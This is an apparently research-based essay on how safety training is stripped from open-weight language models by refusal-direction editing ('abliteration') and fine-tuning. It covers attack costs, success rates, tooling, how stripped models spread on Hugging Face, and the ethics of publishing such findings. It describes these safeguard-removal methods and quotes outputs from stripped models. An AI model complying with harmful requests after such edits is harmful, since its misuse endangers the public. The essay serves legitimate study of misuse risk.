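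According to Volkov, the computing needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is extrapolated from an ordinary fine-tuning run on a smaller model, so the start of this trend is uncertain. The later figures come from actual attacks, and much of the later drop was due to better fine-tuning software. That software did not come from research on refusals, so the computing cost of an attack would have dropped to a few dollars by the middle of 2024 even if nobody had found the refusal direction.

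*Badllama 3* is especially useful because it puts two kinds of fine-tuning next to the interpretability attack. These are its results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Original model | Standard fine-tuning | Newer fine-tuning | Refusal-direction edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological requests answered | 7% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Cybercrime requests answered | 39% | 100% | 81% | 99% |
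| Harassment requests answered | 8% | 100% | 88% | 80% |
| Requests about illegal activity answered | 6% | 97% | 95% | 88% |
| Knowledge score (MMLU) | 72.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 72.8 |
| Mathematics score | 91.6 | 87.0 | 83.8 | 92.5 |

No method is clearly best at removing refusals. The edit did slightly better on chemical and biological requests but noticeably worse than standard fine-tuning on harassment. Anyone who could fine-tune the model already had an attack about as effective as the new one.

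The mathematics scores are the main sign of an advantage for the edit. On the larger model, fine-tuning lowered the score by about 5 or 8 points, depending on the method, and the edit did not lower it. But Volkov used shortened versions of the standard tests, and on the 8-billion-parameter model all three methods lowered the score, the edit by 4.5 points and fine-tuning by 5.5 and 8.3. In line with the larger model's results, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) later concluded from a comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models that fine-tuning can reduce the quality of a model's responses and that erasing the refusal direction does not. The edit may therefore have given attackers a slightly better model, which is a separate benefit from being cheaper to carry out.

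The cost comparison is incomplete. Volkov expected the edit to be cheaper than either kind of fine-tuning because it requires no training, but left a chart of running times for a later version. Fine-tuning already cost so little that the edit could not save much. The refusal paper's figure for a model of this size, under five dollars, is no lower than Volkov's for standard fine-tuning. The premise is correct if it concerns only the price of computing.

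The timing slightly weakens this conclusion. Volkov published in July 2024, after both the forum post and the paper on the refusal direction. When the post appeared, the lowest of these published prices for a 70-billion-parameter model was Lermen and colleagues' $200, which, unlike Volkov's $2.50, included the training data.

### What the prices leave out

Volkov fine-tuned on two private collections, of roughly 5,000 and 18,000 question-and-answer pairs, that colleagues had built for earlier attacks. Someone without access to these would have had to make or find their own. Zhan and colleagues estimated that altering GPT-4 cost under $245, including $63 for the fine-tuning itself and $135 for the time people spent writing harmful requests. Yang and colleagues also made their own data, generating more than 11,000 questions before settling on their 100, which they checked by hand.

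An interpretability attack needs no harmful answers to train on, so it saves the attacker the work of collecting them, which headline prices for fine-tuning tend to leave out. The saving is smaller if suitable data is already available. Qi and colleagues took their harmful examples from an existing research collection. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, later found 559 datasets on Hugging Face that either contained harmful material or had had refusals removed. At least by 2025, an attacker who knew where to look could fine-tune a model without collecting new data.

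Published costs also tend to cover only the run that worked. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, which gives an idea of how much searching a good result may take. At Volkov's prices for standard fine-tuning, 40 attempts would cost up to $20 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $100 for a 70-billion-parameter one. This is still cheap, and many attackers would stop well before the fortieth attempt.

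The larger difficulty is knowing what to change between attempts and how to recognise success. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge. When they dropped that condition, some of the resulting models gave answers that seemed very harmful but had lost much of the skill needed to make those answers useful. A beginner who checked only whether the model still refused could easily mistake a ruined model for a success. Volkov similarly warns that an attack can have a high success rate even if the model replies with gibberish.

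None of these studies measured the skill required. Specialists carried them out, and nobody tested how many beginners could do the same. The nearest thing to evidence is 10a Labs' survey of stripped models shared online. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) says that before November 2025, removing refusals required a working knowledge of how language models operate internally, whether by fine-tuning or by using the refusal direction. The claim makes sense, though it is a judgement about the methods and not a test of people.

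### Models that needed no stripping

Many people didn't have to remove safety training because, as Volkov notes, most open-weight models had none. Some were base models, and others were uncensored fine-tunes, which hobbyists and small companies had trained to comply with whatever users asked.

Base models are a weaker substitute for a model stripped of its safety training. Yang and colleagues said they attacked chat models instead partly because base models follow instructions poorly. Uncensored fine-tunes are a closer substitute, since they follow instructions and seldom refuse.

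Lin and colleagues provide the best dated count. They traced how models on Hugging Face descend from one another and identified 11,598 that lacked effective safeguards. The monthly number of new ones began to rise in April 2023, when 42 appeared, and reached 872 in March 2025. The rise began a year before the post on the refusal direction. If the monthly number rose steadily, roughly 3,000 of these models were online by April 2024, though this estimate relies on only two data points. About three-quarters of the whole collection are compressed copies of other models, so the number of distinct models by then was probably in the hundreds.

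The oldest models in the count are all dated 2 March 2022, which is almost certainly wrong for some of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) explains that Hugging Face gave the same date to everything uploaded before its records began. Unrestricted models were therefore available even earlier than the count implies.

Their use is harder to measure. The models Lin and colleagues found had an average of 15,461 downloads each, but fewer than 8 per cent had more than 10,000, so a few popular models account for the high average. The most popular, with almost 20 million, is a base model that its developer released without safeguards, and most of its users presumably had ordinary purposes. The totals also run to 2025 and don't separate out downloads made before April 2024.

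Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of 8,608 collections of modified models, points out that someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine downloads it again each time. Hugging Face also hides the count for some models. The study found that most of the 20 modified models it tested were uncensored, as their names suggested. They complied with an average of 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models.

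There is some direct evidence of misuse before April 2024. *Malla* (2024), which appeared that January, examined services built on language models that criminals sold or shared. In their summary, Lin and colleagues count 212 services and eight underlying models. At least four of those models had no effective safeguards. Two were open-weight models available for download, and the other two were older OpenAI models, which were better than the open-weight ones at writing malicious code and phishing emails. Criminals had already found unrestricted models without help from interpretability research.

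The uncensored models of early 2024 did not help anyone who wanted a newer model stripped of its safety training. According to Volkov, it took 20 days for someone to publish a high-quality stripped version of Llama 3 70B. Its name shows that its maker used abliteration, which was then new, although fine-tuning would have cost only a few dollars in computing. One case cannot show how long people would have waited without abliteration, but publication of the method could have made a difference here.

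Small models without safety training would probably have been in good supply even without abliteration. Among the models whose origins Lin and colleagues could determine, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning and 548 from abliteration, excluding merged models and compressed copies. Fine-tuning alone had therefore produced a large supply, though hobbyists did not necessarily prefer it once they had a choice, because some of the fine-tuned models were made long before abliteration was available. In a small sample, the fine-tuned models also answered 78 per cent of harmful requests, slightly more than the 68 per cent answered by abliterated models.

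10a Labs counted about 89 new stripped models a month on Hugging Face from January 2024 until late 2025, the work of roughly 640 individuals and groups. These figures cover both methods and mostly describe the period after the refusal post, so they overstate what existed before it. Still, hundreds of people were able and willing to strip a model and share it. Since one uploader is enough, that is nearly enough people that an extra method would hardly change whether a stripped version appears. But models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41 per cent of the models 10a Labs found, because these run on ordinary computers. The number of people who could do the same for the largest models is unknown and surely much smaller.

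### Fine-tuning attacks in 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning still works, though developers have had three years to respond to the 2023 studies. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions that researchers had specially trained to resist attack. They used nine kinds of tampering, nearly all forms of fine-tuning. For every model, at least one kind raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score for general knowledge.

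Fine-tuning on harmless data still weakens refusals, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) used the same collection of ordinary instructions on seven newer chat models, three times each. Refusals weakened in all 21 runs, and the share of harmful requests answered rose by a median of 22 percentage points. The 2023 increases were 16 points for Llama 2 and 26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so there is little sign that newer models are more resistant.

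In the same study, fine-tuning on harmless general instructions weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on a narrow task mostly changed them by only a few points. An exception was a set of school mathematics problems, which raised one model's rate by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random starting point typically ended 5 points apart, and in one case 26. Someone who fine-tunes a model for innocent reasons therefore can't easily predict whether it will still refuse afterwards, and an attacker who wants a dependable result would do better with harmful examples.

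None of these studies reports the cost of removing safety training from the largest open-weight models, which now have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. If the cost of computing grew in proportion to size, Volkov's $2.50 for 70 billion parameters would become about $36 for a trillion. The true figure is probably higher, because a model that large does not fit on one chip, and an attacker would have to rent many and make them work together. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network handles each piece of text. The one such model in the November 2026 study answered only 11 to 22 per cent of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, but one model is too few to show that the design itself helps.

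### Who could already do it

The premise holds almost completely for people who knew how to train models. By the end of 2023, several published demonstrations had removed safety training from models by many developers, at prices any professional could pay. The refusal direction gave these people a second method that was about as effective. It may have done less damage to the model's mathematical ability, and it certainly required less work on data.

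It holds less well for people with some technical ability but no experience of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning studies contain no evidence about them either way. Those studies report what it cost specialists to remove safety training, so citing them to show that anyone could do it assumes that everyone has the specialists' skill.

Ordinary users could not remove safety training themselves, but by April 2024 they could download an uncensored model and run it on a home computer. They were worst off just after the release of a large new model, when only older, less capable models had unrestricted versions.

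Awareness of the weakness also varied by group. Researchers knew by October 2023, and sellers of criminal services had been using unrestricted models before *Malla* appeared. By 2025 Lin and colleagues had observed experienced members of underground forums teaching newcomers to build their own alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. Developers knew too, but they rarely published measurements of the weakness. Lermen and colleagues observed that Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its safety training at length without discussing hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, most technical reports on the leading open-weight models still contained no tests of tampering in 2026.

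In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models. Andy Ogles, one of the members, called it frightening how readily available such models were on "kind of the black market", but the public radio station WYSU (2026) pointed out that people download them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public sites.

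## How the refusal finding lowered the skill needed and spread through tools

In early 2024, fine-tuning the refusals out of a model required examples of harmful answers, a training run and enough experience to tell whether it had worked. Arditi and colleagues' method made the answers and the training run unnecessary. It cost under five dollars of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, about as much as fine-tuning did by that summer, so any advantage it gave attackers came mainly from saving them work and expertise.

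### How well the edit worked

The team tested edited models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with an automatic classifier that labels whether an answer carries out the request. For Llama 2, the results depended heavily on the system prompt, the text that a model's operator places before the conversation. The edited 7-billion-parameter version complied with 22.6 per cent of the requests under its default system prompt and 79.9 per cent without it. For the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, the rate was below 10 per cent with the prompt and just over 60 per cent without it. Three edited Qwen models complied with roughly 75 to 85 per cent either way.

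The wording of the prompts probably explains the difference. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model at some length to avoid harmful and unethical content, while Qwen's does little more than call the model a helpful assistant. An edited Llama 2 no longer refuses without being told to, but it can still follow an instruction to refuse.

The higher figure applies to people who run the model on their own machine, because they choose the system prompt. The lower figure applies to people who use an edited model through an app that kept the default prompt. Even without the prompt, the edit failed on a fifth to two-fifths of the requests to Llama 2. Fine-tuning had left the largest Llama 2 refusing only five of 783 requests, although that test counted refusals, while HarmBench applies the stricter standard of a successful answer. On the published numbers, the edit was no stronger than fine-tuning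 against Llama 2 and may have been weaker.

### The argument over whether it beat fine-tuning

Readers raised this point almost immediately in the comments on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post of 27 April 2024. One doubted that someone who wanted the most effective way to remove refusals, and who tuned their fine-tuning carefully, would choose this method. Another accepted that a cheaper way to remove guardrails was a real result, "albeit the opposite of useful", but wanted more benchmarking before anyone confidently called it cheaper.

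A defender of the work replied that fine-tuning can be inconvenient and expensive, and asked the sceptics for evidence that fine-tuning was better. He suggested that the edit might work better where memory or computing power was very tight, though he called this answer fairly speculative. He was also content with a method slightly worse than fine-tuning, because the team's main aim had been to test whether understanding a model's internals could achieve anything on a practical task.

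Nobody in the thread had a direct comparison of the edit and fine-tuning. Volkov tested both on Llama 3 that July and found that they removed refusals about equally well, which largely supports the sceptic on effectiveness.

Skilled fine-tuning is the wrong comparison for judging misuse, though, because only people with experience can do it. Someone without that experience has to choose between the edit, a clumsy attempt at fine-tuning and giving up.

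The same thread contains hints that the original method was still hard to use. The team had published a notebook of runnable code demonstrating the method. One reader could not apply it to Llama 3 because a software library it relied on did not yet support that model. Another reproduced the result on several models, but on Llama 3 only for some narrow prompts. Both read technical posts about model internals and were comfortable running research code. Most other people could not use the method until someone packaged it as a tool, even though it required no training run.

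### From a notebook to a single command

Within days, people began packaging the finding for others to use, mostly outside the research team. The stripped copy of Llama 3 70B that Volkov recorded appeared less than two weeks after the forum post. According to *what does abliteration actually cost*, another forum post, about a widely used edited model, one developer turned the finding into a software library and another wrote a guide to it. The guide is dated 13 June 2024, a few days before the research paper came out.

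| What people published | When | Who published it | What it made unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | April 2024, then the June paper | The research team | Harmful example answers and a training run |
| Demonstration notebook | April 2024 | The research team | Turning the mathematics into code |
| Ready-made models | From May 2024 | Hobbyists | Editing a model at all |
| Library and guide | By mid-June 2024 | Two independent developers | Adapting research code without help |
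| Compressed copies | Throughout 2024 and 2025 | Volunteers who repackage models | Expensive hardware |
| Automated tool | November 2025 | An independent developer | Knowing how a model works inside |
| Paid hosting | By early 2026 | Companies | Having any hardware or installing anything |

The researchers contributed only the finding and the notebook, but the speed at which the first stripped Llama 3 appeared suggests that the finding would have mattered even without the hobbyists' work. Its maker had neither the guide nor the paper, so the forum post was evidently enough for a competent programmer.

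A notebook without a convincing finding had much less effect. In the thread, Andy Zou pointed out that his group's public code, released about six months earlier, contained a demonstration that bypassed a model's refusals by a closely related method. The refusal team replied that it showed one prompt on one model, that the accompanying paper did not report the result, and that they had not known of it. When they had tried a similar approach, they could not consistently bypass refusals while keeping the model coherent. Zou's group disputed the suggestion that their models had become incoherent.

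Whoever was right about priority, working code of some kind had been public for half a year without starting a wave of models stripped of refusal. The forum post started that wave. It offered a simple explanation of why the method worked, evidence across many models and a permanent version of the edit. Llama 3 had come out nine days earlier and many people wanted an unrestricted copy, which may also have helped. But if the comparison is fair, the finding gave people a reason to believe the method would work on the next model they tried, which packaging alone had not done.

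The guide and the library brought the method to people who could follow instructions in a programming language, but they still had to choose how to apply the edit to each model and judge the result. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four publicly available tools on sixteen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. One tool worked on only five of the models and another on all sixteen. Processing a model took from two minutes to nearly two hours, so by then time and computing were no longer much of an obstacle for models of this size.

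The automated tool released in November 2025 took over the choosing and judging. The user types a single command, and the tool tries many variations of the edit and scores each one. 10a Labs found no models made with it on Hugging Face in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5 per cent of that month's new stripped models. People published about 89 stripped models a month before the tool's release and an average of about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

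The tool accounts for only part of that increase. If it produced about 55 per cent of the later output, other methods still produced some 150 models a month, well above the earlier total for all methods combined. The tool would then be responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, and something else, perhaps growing interest or a larger choice of models to edit, for the rest. The comparison is rough, since a 22-month average may hide a rise that had already begun, but it gives no sign that the tool displaced other methods.

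It also changed who was publishing. The number of accounts that had produced at least one stripped model grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. Just under half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used fine-tuning. One account stripped models from 72 families in 79 days.

That sort of coverage may matter more than the total. Hundreds of capable people were already at work, so one of them was nearly certain to release a stripped version of a popular small model anyway. An account that processes almost one model family a day also strips models that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and it gets to new ones sooner.

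Recent versions of the tool no longer depend on the 2024 discovery. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) explains that the tool's default method no longer uses refusal directions. It instead searches for a change to the weights that makes a model's internal response to harmful requests resemble its response to harmless ones. The method's designer says that editing a direction often works badly on the latest models. Young's tests of five pairs of older and newer models supported this only in part, because resistance depended on the pair, the method and how far the edited model was allowed to drift from the original. If the refusal finding had not been published, the newer method might still have been developed, though probably later, since its designer was improving on the earlier one.

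### Copies, apps and paid services

Volunteers compress stripped models so that they can run on ordinary computers. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face. Only 24 per cent of the people who stripped models also compressed them. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, and one of these accounts takes public requests.

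Repackagers need to know about file formats but nothing about refusals. If Hugging Face removes a stripped model, their compressed copies remain under other accounts and in separate registries, from which users can install a model with one command. One of the three large repackagers, whose 936 copies made up 11 per cent of the total, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models.

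Registries seem to have increased everyday use of stripped models more than any advance in removing refusals did. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared, and coincided with the growth of a popular registry. The projects' documentation mentioned that registry three times as often as direct downloads from Hugging Face.

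Thirty per cent of the projects use one family of uncensored models. Its creator was making uncensored models by fine-tuning in 2023, before anyone had described the refusal direction. 10a Labs attributes the family's popularity mainly to its place in the registry, so most developers apparently chose whatever was easiest to install.

Paid hosting removes the remaining obstacles. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to 144 models, including ordinary commercial ones and several advertised as uncensored. One costs 20 cents per million tokens (pieces of text) that a customer sends. The company commissioned a stripped model from the creator of the popular family, who used both fine-tuning and an edit to the weights. The company reports that this model refuses 2.2 per cent of the time. Volunteers have made 73 further copies of it. The company also sells a model stripped with the automated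 tool.

However, the criminal services described in *Malla* were selling hosted access to uncensored models before the refusal finding. Abliteration gave such sellers newer models to offer, but their business did not depend on it.

Chat apps are probably the easiest way for people without technical knowledge to use stripped models. 10a Labs found 110 projects that connect these models to the messaging service Telegram, where using one is no harder than sending a message.

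### What the counts measure

The most common evidence that the refusal paper had large effects is the number of models made with its method. A follow-up comment in the forum thread pointed to more than 2,000 models on Hugging Face labelled "abliterated". Neel Nanda later put the number at about 5,000. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July 2026.

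These figures count different things. Stokel-Walker's count includes models tagged "uncensored", many of them made by fine-tuning. 10a Labs had already found 12,360 relevant entries four months earlier because it searched for many more terms and included compressed copies, mixtures of models and harmful datasets. Including or excluding copies can double or halve a count. The growth is real, but these figures can't be used to calculate an annual rate.

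A label also doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped refusing. In one of Young's 2026 tests, an edited model refused more often than the original. Tools usually detect refusals by looking for phrases such as an apology, so they miss answers that avoid those phrases but still don't help. One user of such a tool reported that this method found 3 to 5 refusals in every 100 answers, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. In Young's larger test, however, phrase-matching agreed with an independent judge on average, although the two differed by about 7 percentage points on a typical model.

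Compliance does not imply ability either. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. A model that attempts a task it cannot do adds to the count but poses very little additional danger.

Downloads would measure use better than uploads do, and they are heavily concentrated in a few models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035 per cent, accounted for 80 per cent of all downloads. Stripped models appear to follow the same pattern. Of the 5,000 or so that Nanda mentioned, three had more than 100,000 downloads. Thousands of the others may have had hardly any users, so the difference between 2,000 and 6,500 models could mean a large change in use or almost none.

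Outsiders also cannot use public download figures to compare use before and after the forum post, because Hugging Face publishes a running total for each model without a breakdown by date. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the site's internal records, which give weekly downloads back to June 2020 with duplicates removed. The paper studies the balance of power between countries and developers, but someone with the same access could test whether total downloads of uncensored models rose after April 2024, or whether users merely moved from fine-tuned models to abliterated ones.

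That question of displacement is central to marginal risk. Suppose 1,000 people download an abliterated model. If 900 of them would otherwise have used a fine-tuned model of similar quality, publication gave 100 people something new. If only 200 would have done so, it gave 800 people something new, though the download count is the same. Lin and colleagues found that by 2025, fine-tuned models outnumbered abliterated ones about three to one among those whose origin they could determine. That ratio and the popularity of the older fine-tuned family in apps suggest that people had acceptable alternatives, at least for smaller models. They reveal little about the alternatives available to someone who wanted a particular new model in the week of its release.

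10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 software projects, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. The largest category was general chatbots, at 37 per cent, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing at 16 per cent each. The classifications cover only publicly posted code, and a language model made those for the Hugging Face entries. They do not show how many people ran a project, whether it worked or whether it harmed anybody, and they miss code from criminals careful enough not to post it on GitHub.

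### Second thoughts

In a comment written after the paper had passed 400 citations, Nanda recalled that the team had discussed the risk of publishing at the time. He had thought publishing was clearly fine, because anyone who cared about jailbreaking a model could cheaply fine-tune it, and one such person could supply everyone else. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote, explaining that there had been real demand.

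He guessed that the edit was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, which matters particularly to open-source developers with few resources, and that other people had made good libraries and tutorials for it. That fits the record of how the method spread. He also conceded that many people who had not bothered to fine-tune a model did bother to make this edit.

But Nanda did not think publication was a mistake. He thought jailbroken open models would have been available anyway and that the paper had made no big difference there. He had hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards were, and it probably did, though he did not know whether anything had changed as a result. He thought the paper's effect on research outweighed all of this. It had inspired at least some work inside every leading AI laboratory, including a Meta study on guarding against the technique.

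The two halves of Nanda's reassessment are compatible, because hobbyists may have switched to abliteration for convenience and still produced about as many stripped models as they would have with fine-tuning. The evidence supports his claim for small models, which make up much of the supply. The claim is less secure for large models and for the first weeks after a release, when fewer people can do the work and an easier method can bring the first upload forward. Nanda supervised the paper and has an interest in its reputation, but he offered the admission without much prompting and called his estimates of the effects guesses.

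Andy Arditi, the paper's first author, sounded less settled in November 2026 than his team had in April 2024, when they did not believe the method introduced any new risk. "I honestly feel a bit torn", he told Stokel-Walker in an interview for Transformer. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, Arditi wants a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with almost every restriction removed, with researchers looking for ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

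The developer of the automated tool calls safety training "censorship", and told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. He also maintains, in 何's account, that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody has surveyed the users, so he may be right that most are harmless. But general chat is by far the most common use among the projects on GitHub, which gives less support to his claim about research. Young does give examples of research that refusals obstruct, including simulated attacks on computer systems and studies of bias.

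Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws, but he considers their free distribution an obvious risk and "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that is different from supplying everyone with models without them. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, partly because nobody controls a model after its release.

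Hugging Face has not set a clear rule for which stripped models it allows. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a stripped copy of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese model, which the copy's maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but it left similar models up. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently.

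### The comparison with published exploits

Researchers who defend work on abliteration often point out that publishing flaws is an established practice in computer security. Young argued in 2025 that hiding vulnerabilities protects no one, since attackers eventually find them while defenders remain unaware. He cited Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. He wrote that a safeguard anyone with a tutorial can remove is "a speed bump" and not a security mechanism.

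This is a sound standard for designers, who should not count on attackers' ignorance. But it is about how to build a system, and doesn't cover what happens when someone publishes a way into an existing system that was built badly. Even a weak safeguard slows some attackers. Whether removing it leads to more harm is an empirical question, and computer security has some evidence on it.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) studied 18 software flaws that attackers had been exploiting before the public knew of them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times, which suggests that publication can matter even when some attackers already know about a weakness. The study does not isolate the effect of exploit code, because attackers can also learn from the patches, news coverage and technical descriptions that disclosure brings. The flaws may also have been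 unusually attractive targets, since attackers had already chosen to exploit them.

*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used decoy computers to record attacks and found that the effect of disclosure depends on what people already knew. Attacks spiked when a company patched a previously secret flaw, presumably because the patch revealed where the flaw was, but fell when it patched a flaw that was already public. This gives some support to the argument that a publication on removing refusals adds less when the weakness is already known. But a competent attacker who knows about a software flaw can usually exploit it, whereas a person who knew in 2023 that fine-tuning removed refusals might have been unable to do the fine-tuning.

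The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how a ready-made exploit lowers the skill an attacker needs. Microsoft had released a patch in March. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Within a month someone had built it into a self-spreading program that infected more than 200,000 unpatched computers. The attackers needed only enough skill to combine the exploit with other software, since others had already discovered the flaw and written a reliable exploit. One case does not show how often this happens, and the exploit was a leaked weapon of professional quality, unlike a researcher's demonstration.

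This evidence suggests that usable attack code probably increases attacks in the short run. Computer security researchers accept that risk because publication also speeds up repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether the same tradeoff holds for AI. They consider how likely attackers are to acquire the knowledge anyway, how well attackers can apply it, and how easily defenders can find a fix and get people to adopt it. Software flaws are often easy to fix because a company can write a patch and send it to every user. Many misuses of AI have no comparable fix, or one that requires slow social change, so Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply adopting the disclosure habits of computer security.

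Open-weight models are especially hard to protect with patches. The person who removes a model's refusals is altering their own copy and would have no reason to install a patch, even if the developer could supply one. The potential victims are other people, who cannot protect themselves by updating the model.

Stripping refusals from a model is also less alarming than exploiting software. Running an exploit against someone else's computer is itself an attack, but a stripped model harms nobody until its user does something harmful with the answers, and many users never will. A hundredfold rise in stripped models might therefore do far less damage than a hundredfold rise in attacks on computers.

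Security researchers commonly ease the trade-off by telling the manufacturer privately and waiting, often about 90 days, before they publish. This would have had limited value for refusals. Meta released Llama 3 nine days before the forum post, and after the release it could not change copies people had already downloaded, however much notice it got. A delay could have helped only with models still in training, and only if their developers had known how to make refusals withstand the edit.

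## How much capability remains after refusal is removed

Publishing a new way to remove refusals can add risk even when removal is already cheap. If fine-tuning damages a model and an interpretability attack does not, the attacker gets a more capable model for the same few dollars. This raises h in the marginal risk formula, which is the extra harm that a model stripped of refusals makes possible compared with the next best alternative. Here, that alternative is the same model with its refusals fine-tuned away, or the intact model under a prompt attack.

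A model can comply with a request, in the sense of attempting it, without being competent enough to give a useful answer. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb, it produced a recipe involving baking soda and Epsom salt, with tips on making the bomb more colourful and fragrant. A test that only counts refusals would record this useless recipe as a successful attack.

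### Scores before and after the edit

Arditi's team ran standard tests on all 13 of their models before and after removing the refusal direction. The table shows scores for the largest model in each family. MMLU tests academic knowledge, GSM8K contains multi-step school math problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
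|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. Excluding TruthfulQA, the average loss across all models and tests was under 1 per cent, and most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. Qwen 14B and 72B had no comparable loss in mathematics, so the problem does not seem to affect the whole Qwen family.

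The edit does little damage because it erases only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmless requests produce little activation along that direction, so erasing it barely changes the activations for a mathematics problem.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, scores fell for all 13 models, by between 1 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that safety training covers. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise. The edited version acknowledged that there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as fear of public panic.

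In this example, the edited model still had the relevant fact but was less likely to contradict the user. In 2023, Yang and colleagues saw TruthfulQA scores fall after fine-tuning, so removing safety training by any method probably causes the loss. This loss could make a stripped model slightly less useful to a misuser with a mistaken plan, because the model is less likely to point out the mistake. But the effect is partial. When the researchers asked an edited Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there was none.

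### Later tests

Other people's tools do not always preserve capability as well. In December 2025, Young reported scores for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each edited separately with three publicly available tools. Across the nine combinations, MMLU scores fell by 0 to 1.6 points. Changes on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 1.5, and changes on GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

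After refusal was removed, seven of the nine GSM8K results were within about 1.5 points of the model's original score. One model lost 4.5 points with one tool, and another fell from 70.9 to 52.1. A different tool left the second model's score slightly higher, so removing refusals does not necessarily damage mathematical ability.

Young suggests that the parts of a model involved in refusal may overlap with those involved in mathematics. He also raises the simpler possibility that multi-step problems are fragile because one early slip ruins the final answer. The comparison cannot settle this, partly because it did not hold the amount of refusal removed constant, so a tool that leaves mathematics intact may also have left more refusals in place.

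There is some evidence of such a trade-off between models. Young edited eight models with one of the tools and measured how much their responses to harmless prompts shifted. The models that still refused most often had generally changed the most (correlation 0.87). Some models therefore stopped refusing with little side effect, while others changed a lot and still refused up to 54 of 100 harmful requests, a difference that is lost when results are averaged over many models.

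All these scores come from single runs. In his November 2026 study of newer models, Young treats differences of 1 or 2 points as noise. By that standard, the 0.1-point fall in Llama 3 70B's MMLU score and the 0.8-point rise in Qwen 72B's mathematics score are too small to show a change in capability.

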